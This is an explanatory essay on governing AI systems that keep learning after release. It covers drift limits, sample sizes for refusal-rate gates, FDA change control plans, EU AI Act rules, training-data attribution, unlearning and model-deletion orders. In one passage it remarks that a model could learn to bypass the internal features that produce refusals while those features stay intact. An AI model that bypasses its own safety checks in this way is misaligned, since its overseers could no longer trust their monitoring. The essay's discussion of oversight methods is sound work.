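The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative has proposed one such rule, which would require a deployed model to stay within a measurable distance of the version evaluators tested. If it moved too far, a new evaluation would start automatically. Evaluators would also state how long they expect their results to remain valid. The Initiative acknowledges that none of these ideas is fully developed.

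One difficulty is how to measure the distance. Developers can easily calculate how far the weights have moved, but this is a poor guide to how much the model's behaviour has changed. GPT-6 Astra made a small model far better at mathematics by editing a tiny fraction of its weights, so a limit on the share of weights that may change could have let the edit through.

A developer can compare behaviour instead. Let p be the probability that the tested version gives a certain kind of answer, and q the probability that the current version does. The total variation distance is

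D = ½ × Σ |p − q|

where the sum covers all kinds of answer. If CodeBot used to begin every reply with "Certainly" and now begins half of them with "Sure", D for the opening word is 0.5. If it used to refuse 99 per cent of malware requests and now refuses 98 per cent, D for refusals is only 0.01, although the second change matters far more. A single limit on all changes would therefore produce many pointless evaluations or miss dangerous changes. Separate limits for refusals, secure code and other important behaviours would work better, but they protect only what the developer has thought to measure.

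The certified regions of Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues are also a kind of drift limit, though so far only for narrow tasks.

Triggers can also depend on time or on how much the model has learned. For illustration, CodeBot's developer might repeat the full evaluation after 30 days, after a million new examples, or once correct refusals fall below 98 per cent, whichever comes first. The checks that set off these triggers must be frequent enough for the rate of updates. At Composer's pace, weekly checks would be about 33 updates apart.

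The Initiative also hopes that interpretability, the study of how models work internally, will help. If researchers knew which 50 internal features produced refusals, software could check them after every update. This might take less work than running thousands of prompts and reveal damage before the model's behaviour changed. Researchers don't yet have mature tools for following such features through training. Even with those tools, finding the features intact would not prove that the model still refused, because it might have learned to bypass them.

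### How many prompts a test needs

Suppose CodeBot's reference version correctly refuses 99 per cent of harmful requests, and its developer wants to detect a fall to 98 per cent. The number of prompts needed for each version is about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁ × (1 − p₁) + p₂ × (1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two refusal rates. The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5 per cent in a two-sided test, which looks for a change in either direction. The 0.84 gives the test 80 per cent power, meaning an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall of this size. The result is

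7.84 × (0.0099 + 0.0196) ÷ 0.0001 ≈ 2,300

With only 200 prompts, the developer would expect two failures from the old version and four from the new one, a difference that could easily be chance. Detecting a smaller change takes far more prompts, about 163,000 per version for a fall from 99 to 98.9 per cent.

The developer can reduce these numbers by giving both versions the same prompts and counting only those on which they differ. If the new version answers 1.25 per cent of all the prompts after the old one refused them, and refuses 0.25 per cent that the old one answered, about 1,200 prompts are enough. The reduction is smaller if the versions disagree often.

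Grading the answers also takes time. At 30 seconds each, a person would need about 19 hours to grade 2,300 answers, nearly as long as four of Composer's cycles. Software is faster but makes mistakes. If a grading model marked one correct refusal in a hundred as a failure, the reference version's apparent failure rate would roughly double, from 1 to 2 per cent.

### Small losses that add up

Suppose the gate passes any checkpoint whose refusal rate is at most 0.1 percentage points below the previous version's. If each update lowers the rate by the full 0.1 points, 120 updates in a row will pass while the rate falls from 99 to 87 per cent. At one update every five hours, this takes 25 days.

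Comparing each update with a fixed reference version prevents this. If the developer allows a total loss of one point from the original 99 per cent, the first ten updates pass and the eleventh fails. Comparing each update with the previous version still helps find which one caused a sudden problem.

The calculation assumes perfect measurements. If each version is tested on a separate set of 2,300 prompts, the measured difference between two versions typically varies by about 0.3 points by chance. An update that changed nothing would therefore fail the 0.1-point gate more than a third of the time, while one that lowered the refusal rate by 0.3 points would pass about a quarter of the time. A team used to false alarms might rerun failed tests until they passed. Small losses are easier to detect when each version is compared with a fixed reference, because the losses add up across updates until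 they are large enough for the test to detect.

The reference version will eventually go out of date, and replacing it can let small losses add up again. If the lender or CodeBot's developer chose a new reference every month and allowed a one-point loss from each, the losses could total 12 points in a year. A new reference should have to pass the full evaluation and meet the original minimum score, unless someone explicitly decides to change that minimum.

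### Using the same test hundreds of times

If a team runs one test on 200 checkpoints and releases the highest scorer, it is partly selecting for luck. Suppose all 200 have a true accuracy of 90 per cent and the test has 1,000 examples. If their chance errors are independent, the highest score will be about 92.6 per cent on average, which overstates the released model's accuracy by 2.6 points. Successive checkpoints usually make many of the same mistakes, so the overestimate is smaller in practice.

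Reusing a test set can do less harm than this suggests. In 2019 Recht and colleagues built new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, two image collections that researchers had used for years. Models' accuracy was 3 to 15 percentage points lower on the new CIFAR-10 test and 11 to 14 points lower on the new ImageNet test, but models that had done better on the old tests generally also did better on the new ones. The researchers found little sign that repeated use had caused the drop, and thought the new images were slightly harder.

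Those models did not learn from the test images, but a live product might learn from its test material, for example if users pasted test questions into their conversations. Its score could then rise because it had memorised the answers.

Frequent testing also produces false alarms. With 120 updates and a 5 per cent two-sided test, the developer can expect about three apparent falls even if nothing has changed. It should check each alarm on new prompts, since the same prompts may reproduce the same chance result.

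A developer can limit these problems by keeping one test set for everyday use and another only for major releases. It can also regularly replace some questions in the everyday set and run the reference version on the new ones so that scores remain comparable.

### Change plans for medical devices

In the United States, the manufacturer of a medical device can have some release rules approved along with the device. In general, the manufacturer must apply to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) again before making a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. Since December 2022, the law has exempted changes that follow a predetermined change control plan, which is approved with the device and lists the changes the manufacturer may make later and how it will check each one. The exemption applies only if the device remains safe and effective, according to the Congressional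 Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026).

The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), final but non-binding guidance from August 2025, recommends three parts:

- The **description of modifications** lists the specific changes. It states how often they will happen, whether software or people will make them, and whether all devices will change alike or each hospital's device will adapt separately.
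- The **modification protocol** explains how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain the model, test the result and install the update. It sets the scores that each new version must reach.
- The **impact assessment** weighs the benefits and risks of each change, including bias, and considers what happens when several changes combine.

*FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025) says the protocol should also cover monitoring and the conditions for a rollback. The FDA's December 2024 edition of the guidance recommends comparing each new version with both the original device and the latest version, which guards against small losses that add up across updates. If a new version misses its required scores and the manufacturer can't resolve the failure, the manufacturer should record the failure and not release the update.

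A similar safeguard applies when a company seeks clearance by showing that its new device is equivalent to one already on the market. If the older device has a change plan, the company must compare its new device with the version from before any changes under that plan. It can use the updated version only after the FDA has cleared that version through a later application.

One of the FDA's hypothetical examples is intensive care software that sounds an alarm when a patient becomes unstable. The plan allows the manufacturer to retrain the model to reduce false alarms, as long as its sensitivity, the share of real emergencies it detects, doesn't fall more than an agreed amount below the original. Suppose the original sensitivity is 90 per cent and the lowest acceptable level is 88 per cent. If the new version detects 900 of 1,000 emergencies in testing, the margin of error is about 1.9 points,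 so its true sensitivity could be as low as 88.1 per cent and the update passes. If it detects 450 of 500, the measured sensitivity is still 90 per cent, but the margin of error is about 2.6 points. The true sensitivity could then be as low as 87.4 per cent, so the update fails because the test included too few emergencies.

In another version of the example, the manufacturer finds that the retrained model can also predict instability before it begins. The existing plan contains no method for testing such predictions, so the manufacturer needs a new submission to advertise this ability.

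A listed change also needs a new submission if the manufacturer departs from the protocol. In one example, a company retrains a model that recommends ventilator settings. It follows the planned retraining but has to use a different standard for the correct answers, so it must apply again. These plans cannot cover changes to a device's intended use, and most changes to a plan also need a new submission. A company that departs from its plan may be selling the device illegally, and the FDA can seize the device or go to court.

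The guidance allows for updates that software makes automatically, but advises manufacturers to set boundaries for them and discuss them with the FDA early. A manufacturer has to specify what may change and what evidence will justify each change, so it can't get approval for a device that will simply "keep learning". This requirement suits planned retraining much better than learning whose results nobody can predict.

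Few AI devices have such plans. Patryk Dabek and colleagues found that only 43 of the 794 AI devices the FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025, or 5.4 per cent, had an authorised plan (Eglovitch, 2026, *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*). The researchers looked for a list of changes, a protocol, an impact assessment and a plan for notifying users, and found all four for 72 per cent of the plans. Some of the gaps may reflect what companies disclose publicly.

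Dabek and colleagues consider the low number a missed opportunity and suspect that unidentified barriers are responsible. But some manufacturers may not want to retrain their models, and others may find it easier to submit an occasional change separately than to predict several years of changes. The count alone isn't enough to tell which of these reasons apply.

### Should medical algorithms stay locked?

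In medicine, people often call a frozen model "locked". Babic, Gerke and colleagues argued against permanent locking in *Algorithms on regulatory lockdown in medicine* (2019). If a regulator approves only the version it examined, patients lose much of the benefit of software that can learn from new cases. Locking also doesn't keep a system reliable, because patients and medical practice change. Babic and colleagues want regulators to ask whether a system works on new data and treats similar patients similarly.

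They also thought regulators should focus less on specifying future changes and more on continuous monitoring and risk assessment. A company can't specify in advance how it will respond to a disease that doesn't yet exist. When Covid-19 reached Michigan's hospital, a plan to retrain the sepsis model once a year would have been little help, but staff who noticed the rise in alerts could switch them off within weeks.

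But monitoring detects many problems only after they have affected patients, and it depends on knowing what the correct result was. A false alarm is often apparent within hours, but a missed cancer may go unnoticed for years. Monitoring is also expensive, and a small hospital may have too few cases to detect a decline in performance. A gate can stop some faulty updates before they are used on patients.

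Locking a model also lets doctors learn which cases it handles badly, because its behaviour stays the same. It stops a hospital's model from learning from outcomes that the model itself has altered, the problem that Adam and colleagues simulated.

Locking a device's model is therefore easiest to justify when errors are serious, staff learn the correct answers late, and the patients change slowly. Updating is easier to justify when conditions change quickly and staff can check results soon afterwards. In either case, somebody has to keep checking that the model still suits the patients.

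### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act applies similar ideas to "high-risk" systems, which include software for assessing people's creditworthiness. The company that develops such a system, or has it developed, and supplies it under its own name is called the provider. Before putting it on the market, the provider must carry out a conformity assessment to show that the system meets the Act's requirements.

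Article 3(23) defines a substantial modification as a change after release that the provider did not foresee or plan in that first assessment. The change must also either affect the system's compliance with the requirements or alter the purpose for which the provider assessed it. Article 43(4) requires a new assessment after a substantial modification.

The same paragraph makes an exception for systems that continue to learn. A change isn't a substantial modification if the provider determined it at the time of the first assessment and described it in the technical documentation. The documentation must also explain how the system will continue to meet the requirements.

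Suppose the lender states in its documentation that it will refit the model every month, keep the weight on missed payments between 0.4 and 1.0, and release a new version only if it is at least 88 per cent accurate. The weight's fall from 0.8 to 0.5 during the strike would then probably count as a predetermined change. Using the scores to choose tenants for the lender's flats would change the system's purpose. It is less clear whether a provider could rely on stating only that the model "will adapt to new data". The Act requires a detailed description, so a phrase that covers almost any change should not be enough, but nobody knows yet how strictly authorities will interpret this requirement.

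In the United States, the FDA reviews a manufacturer's plan before the device goes on sale, but the AI Act lets the provider of a credit-scoring system carry out the conformity assessment itself. The lender's supplier could therefore write its own list of permitted changes and start using it without outside approval, though authorities can examine the documents later.

Under Article 15(4), a provider whose high-risk system continues to learn must eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs influence the inputs for future operations. It must also address any such feedback loops with suitable measures. The Act doesn't set a numerical limit or prescribe a method. The lender might comply by keeping a sample of loans that its model did not choose, or by showing that retraining doesn't steadily raise rejections for one group. To do either, it needs to know which of its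 records the model has affected.

These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026 and August 2027, but a law that took effect on 27 July 2026 delayed them, as The National Law Review reports in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The new dates are 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act, including credit scoring, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by certain EU safety laws. Systems put on the market before the relevant date generally come under the duties only if their design later changes significantly. It is unclear whether routine monthly refitting could count as such a change.

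### Do the rules for general-purpose models assume a finished model?

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative argues that current frameworks, including the AI Act, assume that developing a system is separate from using it. That claim is too broad for high-risk systems, since Articles 15(4) and 43(4) cover learning after release. It fits general-purpose models better, because the Act regulates them in a separate chapter that has no conformity assessment and no equivalent of Article 43(4).

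That chapter partly allows for models that change. Developers must keep their technical documentation up to date, and those whose models pose what the Act terms systemic risk must also evaluate the models and reduce those risks. A different paper titled *Position* (2026), by Arthur Goemans, Dan Altman and colleagues at Google DeepMind and the Centre for the Governance of AI, notes that the EU's code of practice for these developers includes monitoring after release. But it argues that much of AI governance depends on finding and reducing dangerous abilities before release. A model that was safe when tested could become unsafe if it learns from malicious data or accidentally loses its safety training.

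The European Commission's 2025 guidelines include a rule that fits large, separate training runs better than continual learning. A company that modifies someone else's general-purpose model generally becomes the provider of a new model only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power that went into training the original. This spares companies that make minor adaptations from duties meant for major developers. But Qi and colleagues' experiments on refusals showed that a model's behaviour can change greatly with far less computing power than that.

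Goemans and colleagues want companies to keep testing models before release and monitor them more afterwards. They also favour rules for the companies and for the systems they build around their models. They caution that much depends on how developers implement continual learning. As long as companies update their main models in separate releases, evaluators can still test each version before it reaches the public. If these models began to learn from every conversation, regulators could require a list of permitted changes, as the FDA does. That list would be much harder to write for a chatbot than for an intensive care alarm, which has one purpose and a sensitivity that its manufacturer can measure. A chatbot's developer would have to decide which of thousands of behaviours may change, and by how much.

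## Tracing a behaviour to its data and removing it

Tests miss some faults, which developers first learn about from complaints. Suppose the lender's assistant now trains each night on the day's conversations. On 12 June it tells a borrower that she can repay her loan early without a fee. She repays it early, and the lender charges her $400. The lender can easily refund her, but to stop the assistant from misleading other borrowers, it has to find out which checkpoint answered her, what data that checkpoint had been trained on, and which examples caused the mistake.

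### Working back from one answer

Engineers first ask the question again under the same conditions, which requires the checkpoint, the full prompt, and any documents or saved memories the software added to it. If one of those documents was an old price list, the wrong answer may have come from it rather than from the weights.

If the checkpoint gives the wrong answer even with the right price list, the engineers can test earlier checkpoints to find when the fault appeared. With 90 nightly checkpoints, they test the middle one, then the middle of whichever half must contain the change, and repeat. Seven rounds are enough if the fault appeared once and stayed. But the assistant's answers are partly random, so each round requires many answers. Detecting a rise in wrong answers from 2 to 4 per cent takes about 1,100 from each version.

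Suppose the search ends at the update of 3 June, which used 2,000 conversations. The cause is probably among them, though earlier updates may have prepared the change. To get this far and go further, the lender needs records that it can't reconstruct afterwards:

| Question | Records |
|---|---|
| Which version answered? | Checkpoint identifier, prompt, added documents and settings for each reply |
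| What had it learned from? | The checkpoint that each update started from, and a list or snapshot of the examples used |
| Why did those examples get in? | Their source, the terms of consent, and the versions of the filters and labelling guide |
| Can engineers repeat the update? | Training order, step sizes, random seeds, and versions of the software and hardware |

The logs take up little space. In *Unlearning at Scale*, Abdullah X (2025) logged everything needed to repeat exactly a training run of a model with 2.8 billion weights. The log covered 20,256 small batches and filled 4.1 megabytes, while a single checkpoint, including the extra numbers needed to resume training, took 11.1 gigabytes. At Composer's pace of one update every five hours, checkpoints of that size would fill about 19 terabytes a year. A developer may therefore keep every log but only some of the checkpoints.

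### Records that the lender may have to delete

Privacy law can require a company to delete data it would need for such an investigation. Article 17 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right to have their personal data erased, with exceptions such as when the data is needed for legal claims. If a customer whose conversation was in the 3 June update has it erased on 8 June, engineers investigating the complaint can no longer read it.

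The lender could keep a digital fingerprint, or hash, of the text. Nobody can recover the text directly from the hash, but hashing doesn't always protect privacy. For example, anyone who has a plain hash of a phone number can find the number by hashing every possible number and looking for a match.

X's system deletes the text but keeps its identifier and its place in the training order. When engineers repeat the run, the software puts a dummy example with zero weight in that place. X warns that keeping the identifier may conflict with a deletion policy if it reveals who the person was, and suggests replacing it with a coded marker. Deleting the text from the training store also doesn't remove the old checkpoints or any copies in backups and caches. Language models sometimes reproduce their training text, so an old checkpoint may still contain part of the deleted conversation. X does not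 try to settle what the law requires in that case.

A lender could reduce the conflict by keeping full conversations for a fixed period, say 90 days, and then keeping only their category, source and filter results. It could then investigate recent faults thoroughly and older ones only roughly.

### Estimating which examples mattered

Training-data attribution estimates how much each training example contributed to a model's behaviour. The most direct method is to retrain the model without one example and compare the results, but doing this for all 2,000 conversations would take 2,000 training runs. An influence function estimates the result without retraining. For a model trained on n examples, removing example z changes the weights by roughly

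(1 ÷ n) × H⁻¹ × g(z)

Here g(z) is the gradient of the error on z, which measures how much that error changes as each weight changes. H, the Hessian, measures how sharply the total error curves around the current weights. If it curves steeply, changing the weights would greatly increase the error on the other examples, so removing z has little effect.

For example, a model with a single weight could predict how many days late borrowers will pay. Four borrowers were 1, 2, 3 and 10 days late, and training sets the weight to their average, 4. If the error is half the squared difference, H is 1 and the gradient for the last borrower is 4 − 10 = −6. The formula predicts that removing him lowers the weight by 1.5, to 2.5. Retraining without him would lower it to 2, the average of the other three. With hundreds of borrowers the estimate would be almost exact, because each one would have little effect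 on the weight.

The calculation is much harder for large neural networks. For a model with 7 billion weights, H has 49 billion billion entries. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) notes that researchers now use approximations such as EK-FAC, which replaces H with smaller blocks that take little computation to invert. Researchers still need a gradient for every example they want to compare. The formula also assumes that training has settled at the lowest error on one fixed dataset, which never happens when a model is updated nightly. Bae and colleagues showed in 2022 that influence functions are often poor predictors of how a neural network would change if it were retrained without an example.

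Other methods follow the training run step by step, which suits continual learning better. One that Pruthi and colleagues proposed in 2020 multiplies the gradient for the training example at each step by the gradient for the behaviour and by the step size. Suppose the lender wants to know why its credit model became too lenient with a borrower who had missed two payments and later defaulted. One possible cause is the loan from the strike, because training on it lowered the weight on missed payments from 0.8 to 0.72. For that weight, the gradient is 0.8 for the strike loan and −1.2 for the defaulter. With a step size of 0.1, the product is about −0.096, so the method estimates that the strike loan raised the error on the defaulter by 0.096. The actual rise is 0.099. The lender can add up these products for each loan over all steps and rank the loans by their totals.

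The ranking may not identify a single cause, because hundreds of strike loans may each have moved the weight a little. The most influential text may also look harmless, as the number sequences did in the experiments on subliminal learning.

### How far attribution reaches on large models

The fastest tools search for matching text. OLMoTrace, which the Allen Institute for AI released in 2025, searches trillions of tokens of training text in seconds to find passages that match a model's answer word for word. A match shows that the phrase was in the data, but the model might have given the same answer without it.

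Estimating influence takes far more computing. Choe and colleagues compressed the gradients before comparing them, so they could search a billion tokens for the text that most influenced a Llama model with 8 billion weights. Meta had trained that model on about 15,000 times as much text. MAGIC, a 2025 method by Ilyas and Engstrom, predicts the effect of removing examples almost exactly, but it needs the exact training order and has to work back through the whole training run for each answer being traced. Ilyas and Engstrom tested it on small models and on fine-tuning.

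In *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization*, Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026) trace a model's answer to its training data by adjusting the model towards the answer and away from it, then looking for the training texts on which its error changes most. This method beat earlier ones on models with known training data, but Berdoz and colleagues still call attribution a fundamental open problem. *Concept Influence* (2026) traces concepts instead of single answers, which would suit a general complaint, such as that the assistant has become too flattering.

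Different attribution methods can also trace the same behaviour to different data. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns that a single type of method may give an incomplete picture, and that someone acting in bad faith could choose whichever method supports their claim. A company under investigation should therefore say which methods it tried, including those whose results it disliked.

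The lender can check a result by experiment, at little expense because its updates are small. Starting from the checkpoint of 2 June, it could repeat the next night's training ten times, each time leaving out a different 200 of the 2,000 conversations. If the wrong answer disappears in only one of the ten runs, the 200 conversations left out of that run contain something that the error depends on. If it persists in all ten, the harmful examples may be spread across several groups, or the cause may lie in an earlier update. A company that trains a large model once a year can't afford to repeat the training ten times.

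### Rolling back and retraining

Suppose the lender traces the error to 30 conversations in which an employee described a fee waiver that had expired. The quickest remedy is to restore the checkpoint from 2 June. If the lender does this on the morning of 13 June, it discards ten updates, nine of which may have been useful.

To keep the error from returning, the lender has to remove the 30 conversations from the queue and any replay memory before training resumes. It should also look for conversations since 3 June in which the assistant repeated the error, because these may have entered the training data.

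Retraining without the harmful data preserves more of what the assistant has learned. The lender starts from 2 June and repeats all ten updates, leaving out the bad conversations. X showed that retraining can remove the influence of records exactly. In one test, the software removed 1,013 of 20,256 records and repeated the training. All 2.8 billion of the model's parameters matched those from a separate run that had given the same records zero weight. The two runs shared most of their code, so a bug in the shared code could have gone unnoticed. X tested the method only on a single graphics processor.

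The saving depends on where the unwanted examples come in the training order. Training has to restart before the first of them, so removing one randomly placed example requires repeating half the run on average, and removing 20 requires repeating 95 per cent. Removing the 1,013 records took 3,136 seconds, compared with 3,183 for the original run. When the unwanted examples all came late in a smaller run, X had to repeat only 41 per cent of it.

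"The model trained without these data" can mean several things. In X, closing the gaps left by the deleted examples, rather than leaving them empty, produced different weights because it changed how the remaining examples were grouped into batches. Either version is acceptable, but a developer who promises exact removal should say which one it means.

### Ten shards

Developers can reduce the computation needed for later deletions by training separate models on separate parts of the data. Bourtoule and colleagues proposed this method in *Machine Unlearning* (2019) as SISA (sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated). The lender divides its 50,000 loans at random into ten shards of 5,000 and trains a separate model on each. For a new application, it combines the ten models' answers, for instance by majority vote. Within each shard, the lender adds the data in slices and saves the model's weights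 before adding each new slice.

If one borrower withdraws her data, the lender retrains only the model that was trained on her loan, using a tenth of the data. If her loan was in the last slice of that data, the lender can start from the weights saved just before the model was trained on that slice.

The advantage shrinks quickly when requests arrive together. Any given shard has a 0.9¹⁰ chance, or 35 per cent, of containing none of ten randomly chosen loans, so the expected number of shards to retrain is

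10 × (1 − 0.9¹⁰) ≈ 6.5

With 30 deletions, an average of 9.6 shards must be retrained. *Efficient Knowledge Deletion from Trained Models through Layer-wise Partial Machine Unlearning* (2024) lists this retraining burden among SISA's limitations. Processing requests in batches still reduces retraining, since ten deletions handled one at a time would require ten shard retrainings, but people wait longer for their data to be removed.

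Each model also learns from only a tenth of the examples. According to *A Review on Machine Unlearning* (2024), this does not hurt accuracy on simple tasks, but complex tasks need additional methods, such as starting from a model already trained on other data. Ten full-sized language models would cost about ten times as much to run as one. Adding separate weights for each customer is more practical, because if a customer leaves, the developer can delete that customer's weights without changing the shared model.

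### Unlearning without retraining

Approximate unlearning changes the finished model so that it behaves as if it had never learned from certain data. It is attractive when retraining would take months. A common method is gradient ascent, which trains the model to do worse on the unwanted examples. Developers often train the model on other data at the same time to protect its remaining abilities.

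Reversing an old update doesn't work, because later updates depended on it. Suppose two identical strike loans arrive, and training changes only the weight on missed payments. The first loan lowers the weight from 0.8 to 0.72. The model now predicts less risk for such a borrower, so the second loan lowers the weight by only 0.073, to 0.647. Adding back the first step of 0.08 gives 0.727, but a model trained on the second loan alone would have 0.72. This gap is small, but training a large model may involve millions of such steps.

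The result can also depend on the order of earlier training. *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning* (2025) applied unlearning to versions of a 3-billion-weight model trained in six different sequences. Unlearning made one wording of the unwanted answer less likely after all six sequences, but made paraphrases of it less likely after only two. The same method may therefore work on one customer's copy of a model and fail on another's.

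### When the knowledge comes back

Unlearning often seems to succeed until the model is trained on other data. *SoK* (2025), a review of the research, describes experiments in which a small amount of training on related but harmless data brought the knowledge back. It concludes that current methods tend to hide knowledge instead of erasing it. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) report in *Invariance Makes LLM Unlearning Resilient Even to Unanticipated Downstream Fine-Tuning* that even training on unrelated tasks can quickly restore unlearned knowledge. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) points to sentence structure as a cause, so a developer who screens new data only by subject may miss the examples that bring the knowledge back.

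A newer method from Wang and colleagues keeps the knowledge suppressed through later training on mathematics, paraphrase detection and sentiment analysis more reliably than earlier methods did. *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (2026) uses a harder test, which trains the model again on the data it was supposed to forget. Any model will learn from that data, so the test measures how fast it does. With the usual methods, the knowledge returned rapidly. The paper's own method slowed its return but did not match a model retrained without the data.

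These results matter most for products that keep learning, since every update is further training. The lender might remove the fee error on Monday, confirm that it is gone, and find it again on Friday after four ordinary updates. It should therefore require every later checkpoint to pass tests that ask about the fee in several wordings. Approximate unlearning can serve as a stopgap while the lender retrains the model, but it is weak evidence that the model no longer contains somebody's private data.

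### Orders to delete whole models

Regulators can avoid the problem of removing data from a model by ordering a company to delete the model. The US Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, has done this in several cases. An early order, described by Mintz (2024), covered algorithms derived even partly from data illegally collected from Facebook users.

The FTC's case against Everalbum shows how such an order works. Everalbum ran Ever, a photo storage app that about 12 million people had installed. According to the FTC's *Complaint*, in February 2017 the company added a feature that grouped photos by the faces in them. It was on by default, and until April 2019 most users couldn't turn it off. When Everalbum eventually asked users to choose, about a quarter of the 300,000 who answered turned it off.

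Between September 2017 and August 2019, Everalbum also combined millions of faces from users' photos with public datasets to create four training sets. Its software left out blurred, very small and duplicate images. The rules on whose photos to use changed each time:

| Training set | Additional exclusions | What happened to the resulting technology |
|---|---|---|
| Autumn 2017 | None by place or consent | Everalbum tested and discarded it |
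| April 2018 | Apparent residents of the US and EU | Everalbum tested and discarded it |
| June 2018 | Apparent residents of Illinois, Texas, Washington and the EU | Everalbum submitted it to a government laboratory for accuracy testing |
| August 2019 | Users who had not turned face recognition on | Everalbum used it in the app and in products for other businesses |

The FTC alleged that Everalbum misled users about their control over face recognition. It also alleged that the company promised to delete the photos of people who closed their accounts, but kept them all until at least October 2019. DisputeSoft reports that Everalbum settled without admitting or denying the allegations, and that the order became final on 6 May 2021.

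The FTC's *Agreement Containing Consent Order* gave Everalbum 90 days to delete any models or algorithms developed "in whole or in part" using biometric information from Ever's users, and to confirm the deletion in a sworn statement. The company could keep material that another law or a court required it to preserve, but had to tell the FTC what it kept and why. Rohit Chopra, then a commissioner, wrote that the FTC should deprive wrongdoers of technologies built by unlawfully collecting Americans' faces. According to Mintz, the company, by then named Paravision, reported in January 2022 that it had deleted the models.

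Under this wording, nobody had to work out how much any photo had influenced a model. The deletion clause also made no exception for people who had agreed to face recognition, so it seems to have covered even the model from August 2019. For a system that keeps learning, the same wording could cover many checkpoints, because each one starts from the weights of the one before. If the lender had used improperly collected data in March, every later checkpoint would derive partly from that data. The lender's records would show which checkpoints were affected and whether a clean one from February still existed to restart from.

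The FTC has since become more reluctant to use this remedy. *US FTC could be headed away from data-deletion remedies* (Hughes and Whitford, 2026) reports that it was common in privacy settlements under the previous chair, Lina Khan. In July 2025 the White House's AI Action Plan told the FTC to review its orders and, where appropriate, seek to change or set aside any that unduly burden AI innovation (Holland & Knight, *A Look At The FTC's Current Approach To AI Regulation*). In December 2025 the FTC set aside an order against the writing tool Rytr. Perkins Coie, a law firm, sees the agency paying less attention to the use of personal information in training.

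The FTC alleged that the dating site OkCupid had shared users' photos with another company against its own privacy promises, but the settlement with OkCupid on 30 March 2026 required no deletion. The other company, Clarifai, develops face recognition and had received nearly three million photos in 2014. The FTC did not accuse Clarifai of wrongdoing. In April, Clarifai said it had deleted the photos and any models trained on them, according to The Next Web's *Clarifai says it deleted 3 million OkCupid user photos*. It did not say how long it had used the models.

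On the day of the settlement, commissioner Mark Meador said that people see deleting data and algorithms as one of "the more extreme measures", but that all options remained open. The FTC still orders companies to delete data. In June it required an education technology company to erase data it no longer needed after a breach exposed information about 10.1 million students, according to Mealey's *FTC Orders Education Tech Company To Strengthen Security After Student Data Breach* (2026).

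## Who answers for what the system learned

An order to delete a model determines what happens to its weights, but not who should compensate the people the model harmed or whether anyone deserves blame. Those questions are easy to answer when the lender's assistant misquotes a fee, because the lender chose the training data and can refund the $400. They are harder when a system has learned something harmful that nobody intended or expected. Some philosophers believe such cases leave a responsibility gap, meaning a harm for which it would be unfair to hold anyone responsible because nobody controlled the system that caused it.

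### The argument from lost control

Andreas Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, begins with how people divide responsibility for ordinary machines. A manufacturer specifies how a device will behave, usually in a manual, and this lets the operator control it. If someone burns down his house while using a candle normally, he is responsible for the fire. If the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible, because candles aren't supposed to do that. A machine that keeps learning upsets this arrangement, since no manual can describe behaviour that the machine has yet to acquire. The argument can be set out in four steps:

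1. It is fair to hold someone responsible for a harm only if they knew the relevant facts and had control over what happened.
2. The maker of a learning machine can't predict or control what it does once it has learned from its surroundings.
3. The machine's operator and the people around it can't do so either.
4. So if the machine causes harm because of what it has learned, it is unfair to hold anyone responsible.

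Matthias gives the example of elevators that learn the traffic in an office tower. During a week-long conference on the 34th floor, the software should learn to keep idle elevators waiting there, and afterwards it should learn to stop. Suppose it leaves an executive waiting for half an hour, and she misses a meeting at great cost. The manufacturer may be able to prove that average waiting times will approach the minimum in the long run, but that doesn't predict her wait. The software learns by trial and error, so it can't learn without making some mistakes.

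The argument is most persuasive when everyone has been careful. Matthias imagines a robot dog that learns to gallop because this saves battery power, and then runs into a child and injures him. If the manufacturer tested the original walk thoroughly and had no reason to expect galloping, and the parents followed the manual, blaming any of them seems unfair. Matthias adds that giving up learning machines is unrealistic because fixed programs can't handle some of the tasks people now want done. A person also can't supervise 16 elevators in a 90-floor building from moment to moment.

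However, premise 2 assumes that prediction and control go together. An engineer who can't predict what the elevators will learn can still program them to prioritize any call older than five minutes, and a manufacturer can cap the dog's speed. Matthias rejects statistical predictions as an answer because knowing that 97 per cent of elevators run almost optimally doesn't rule out an error in any one of them. But a company that has sold 1,000 such elevators can expect about 30 to do worse, which is reason enough to set a limit, issue a warning or buy insurance. People hold drug companies responsible for known rare side effects without expecting them to predict which patients will be affected.

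### Replies to the argument

One reply to premise 2 is that releasing a learning system is itself a controlled act. Matthias concedes in a footnote that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling such elevators without a proper warning. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci go further in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (2021). They consider a trained military commander culpable if he knowingly deploys an unpredictable system and it unlawfully kills civilians. They say the same of a car company manager who allows a vehicle onto public roads knowing that nobody can adequately predict its behaviour. They are less sure that the engineers are culpable, because engineers have less say in such decisions.

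This reply works best when the release was reckless. If a hospital has good evidence that a learning model will save more patients than it harms, releasing it may be the right decision. In that case, the hospital has done nothing wrong if the model later makes a mistake that nobody could have foreseen. The hospital took a controlled risk, but that alone doesn't make it blameworthy for the result.

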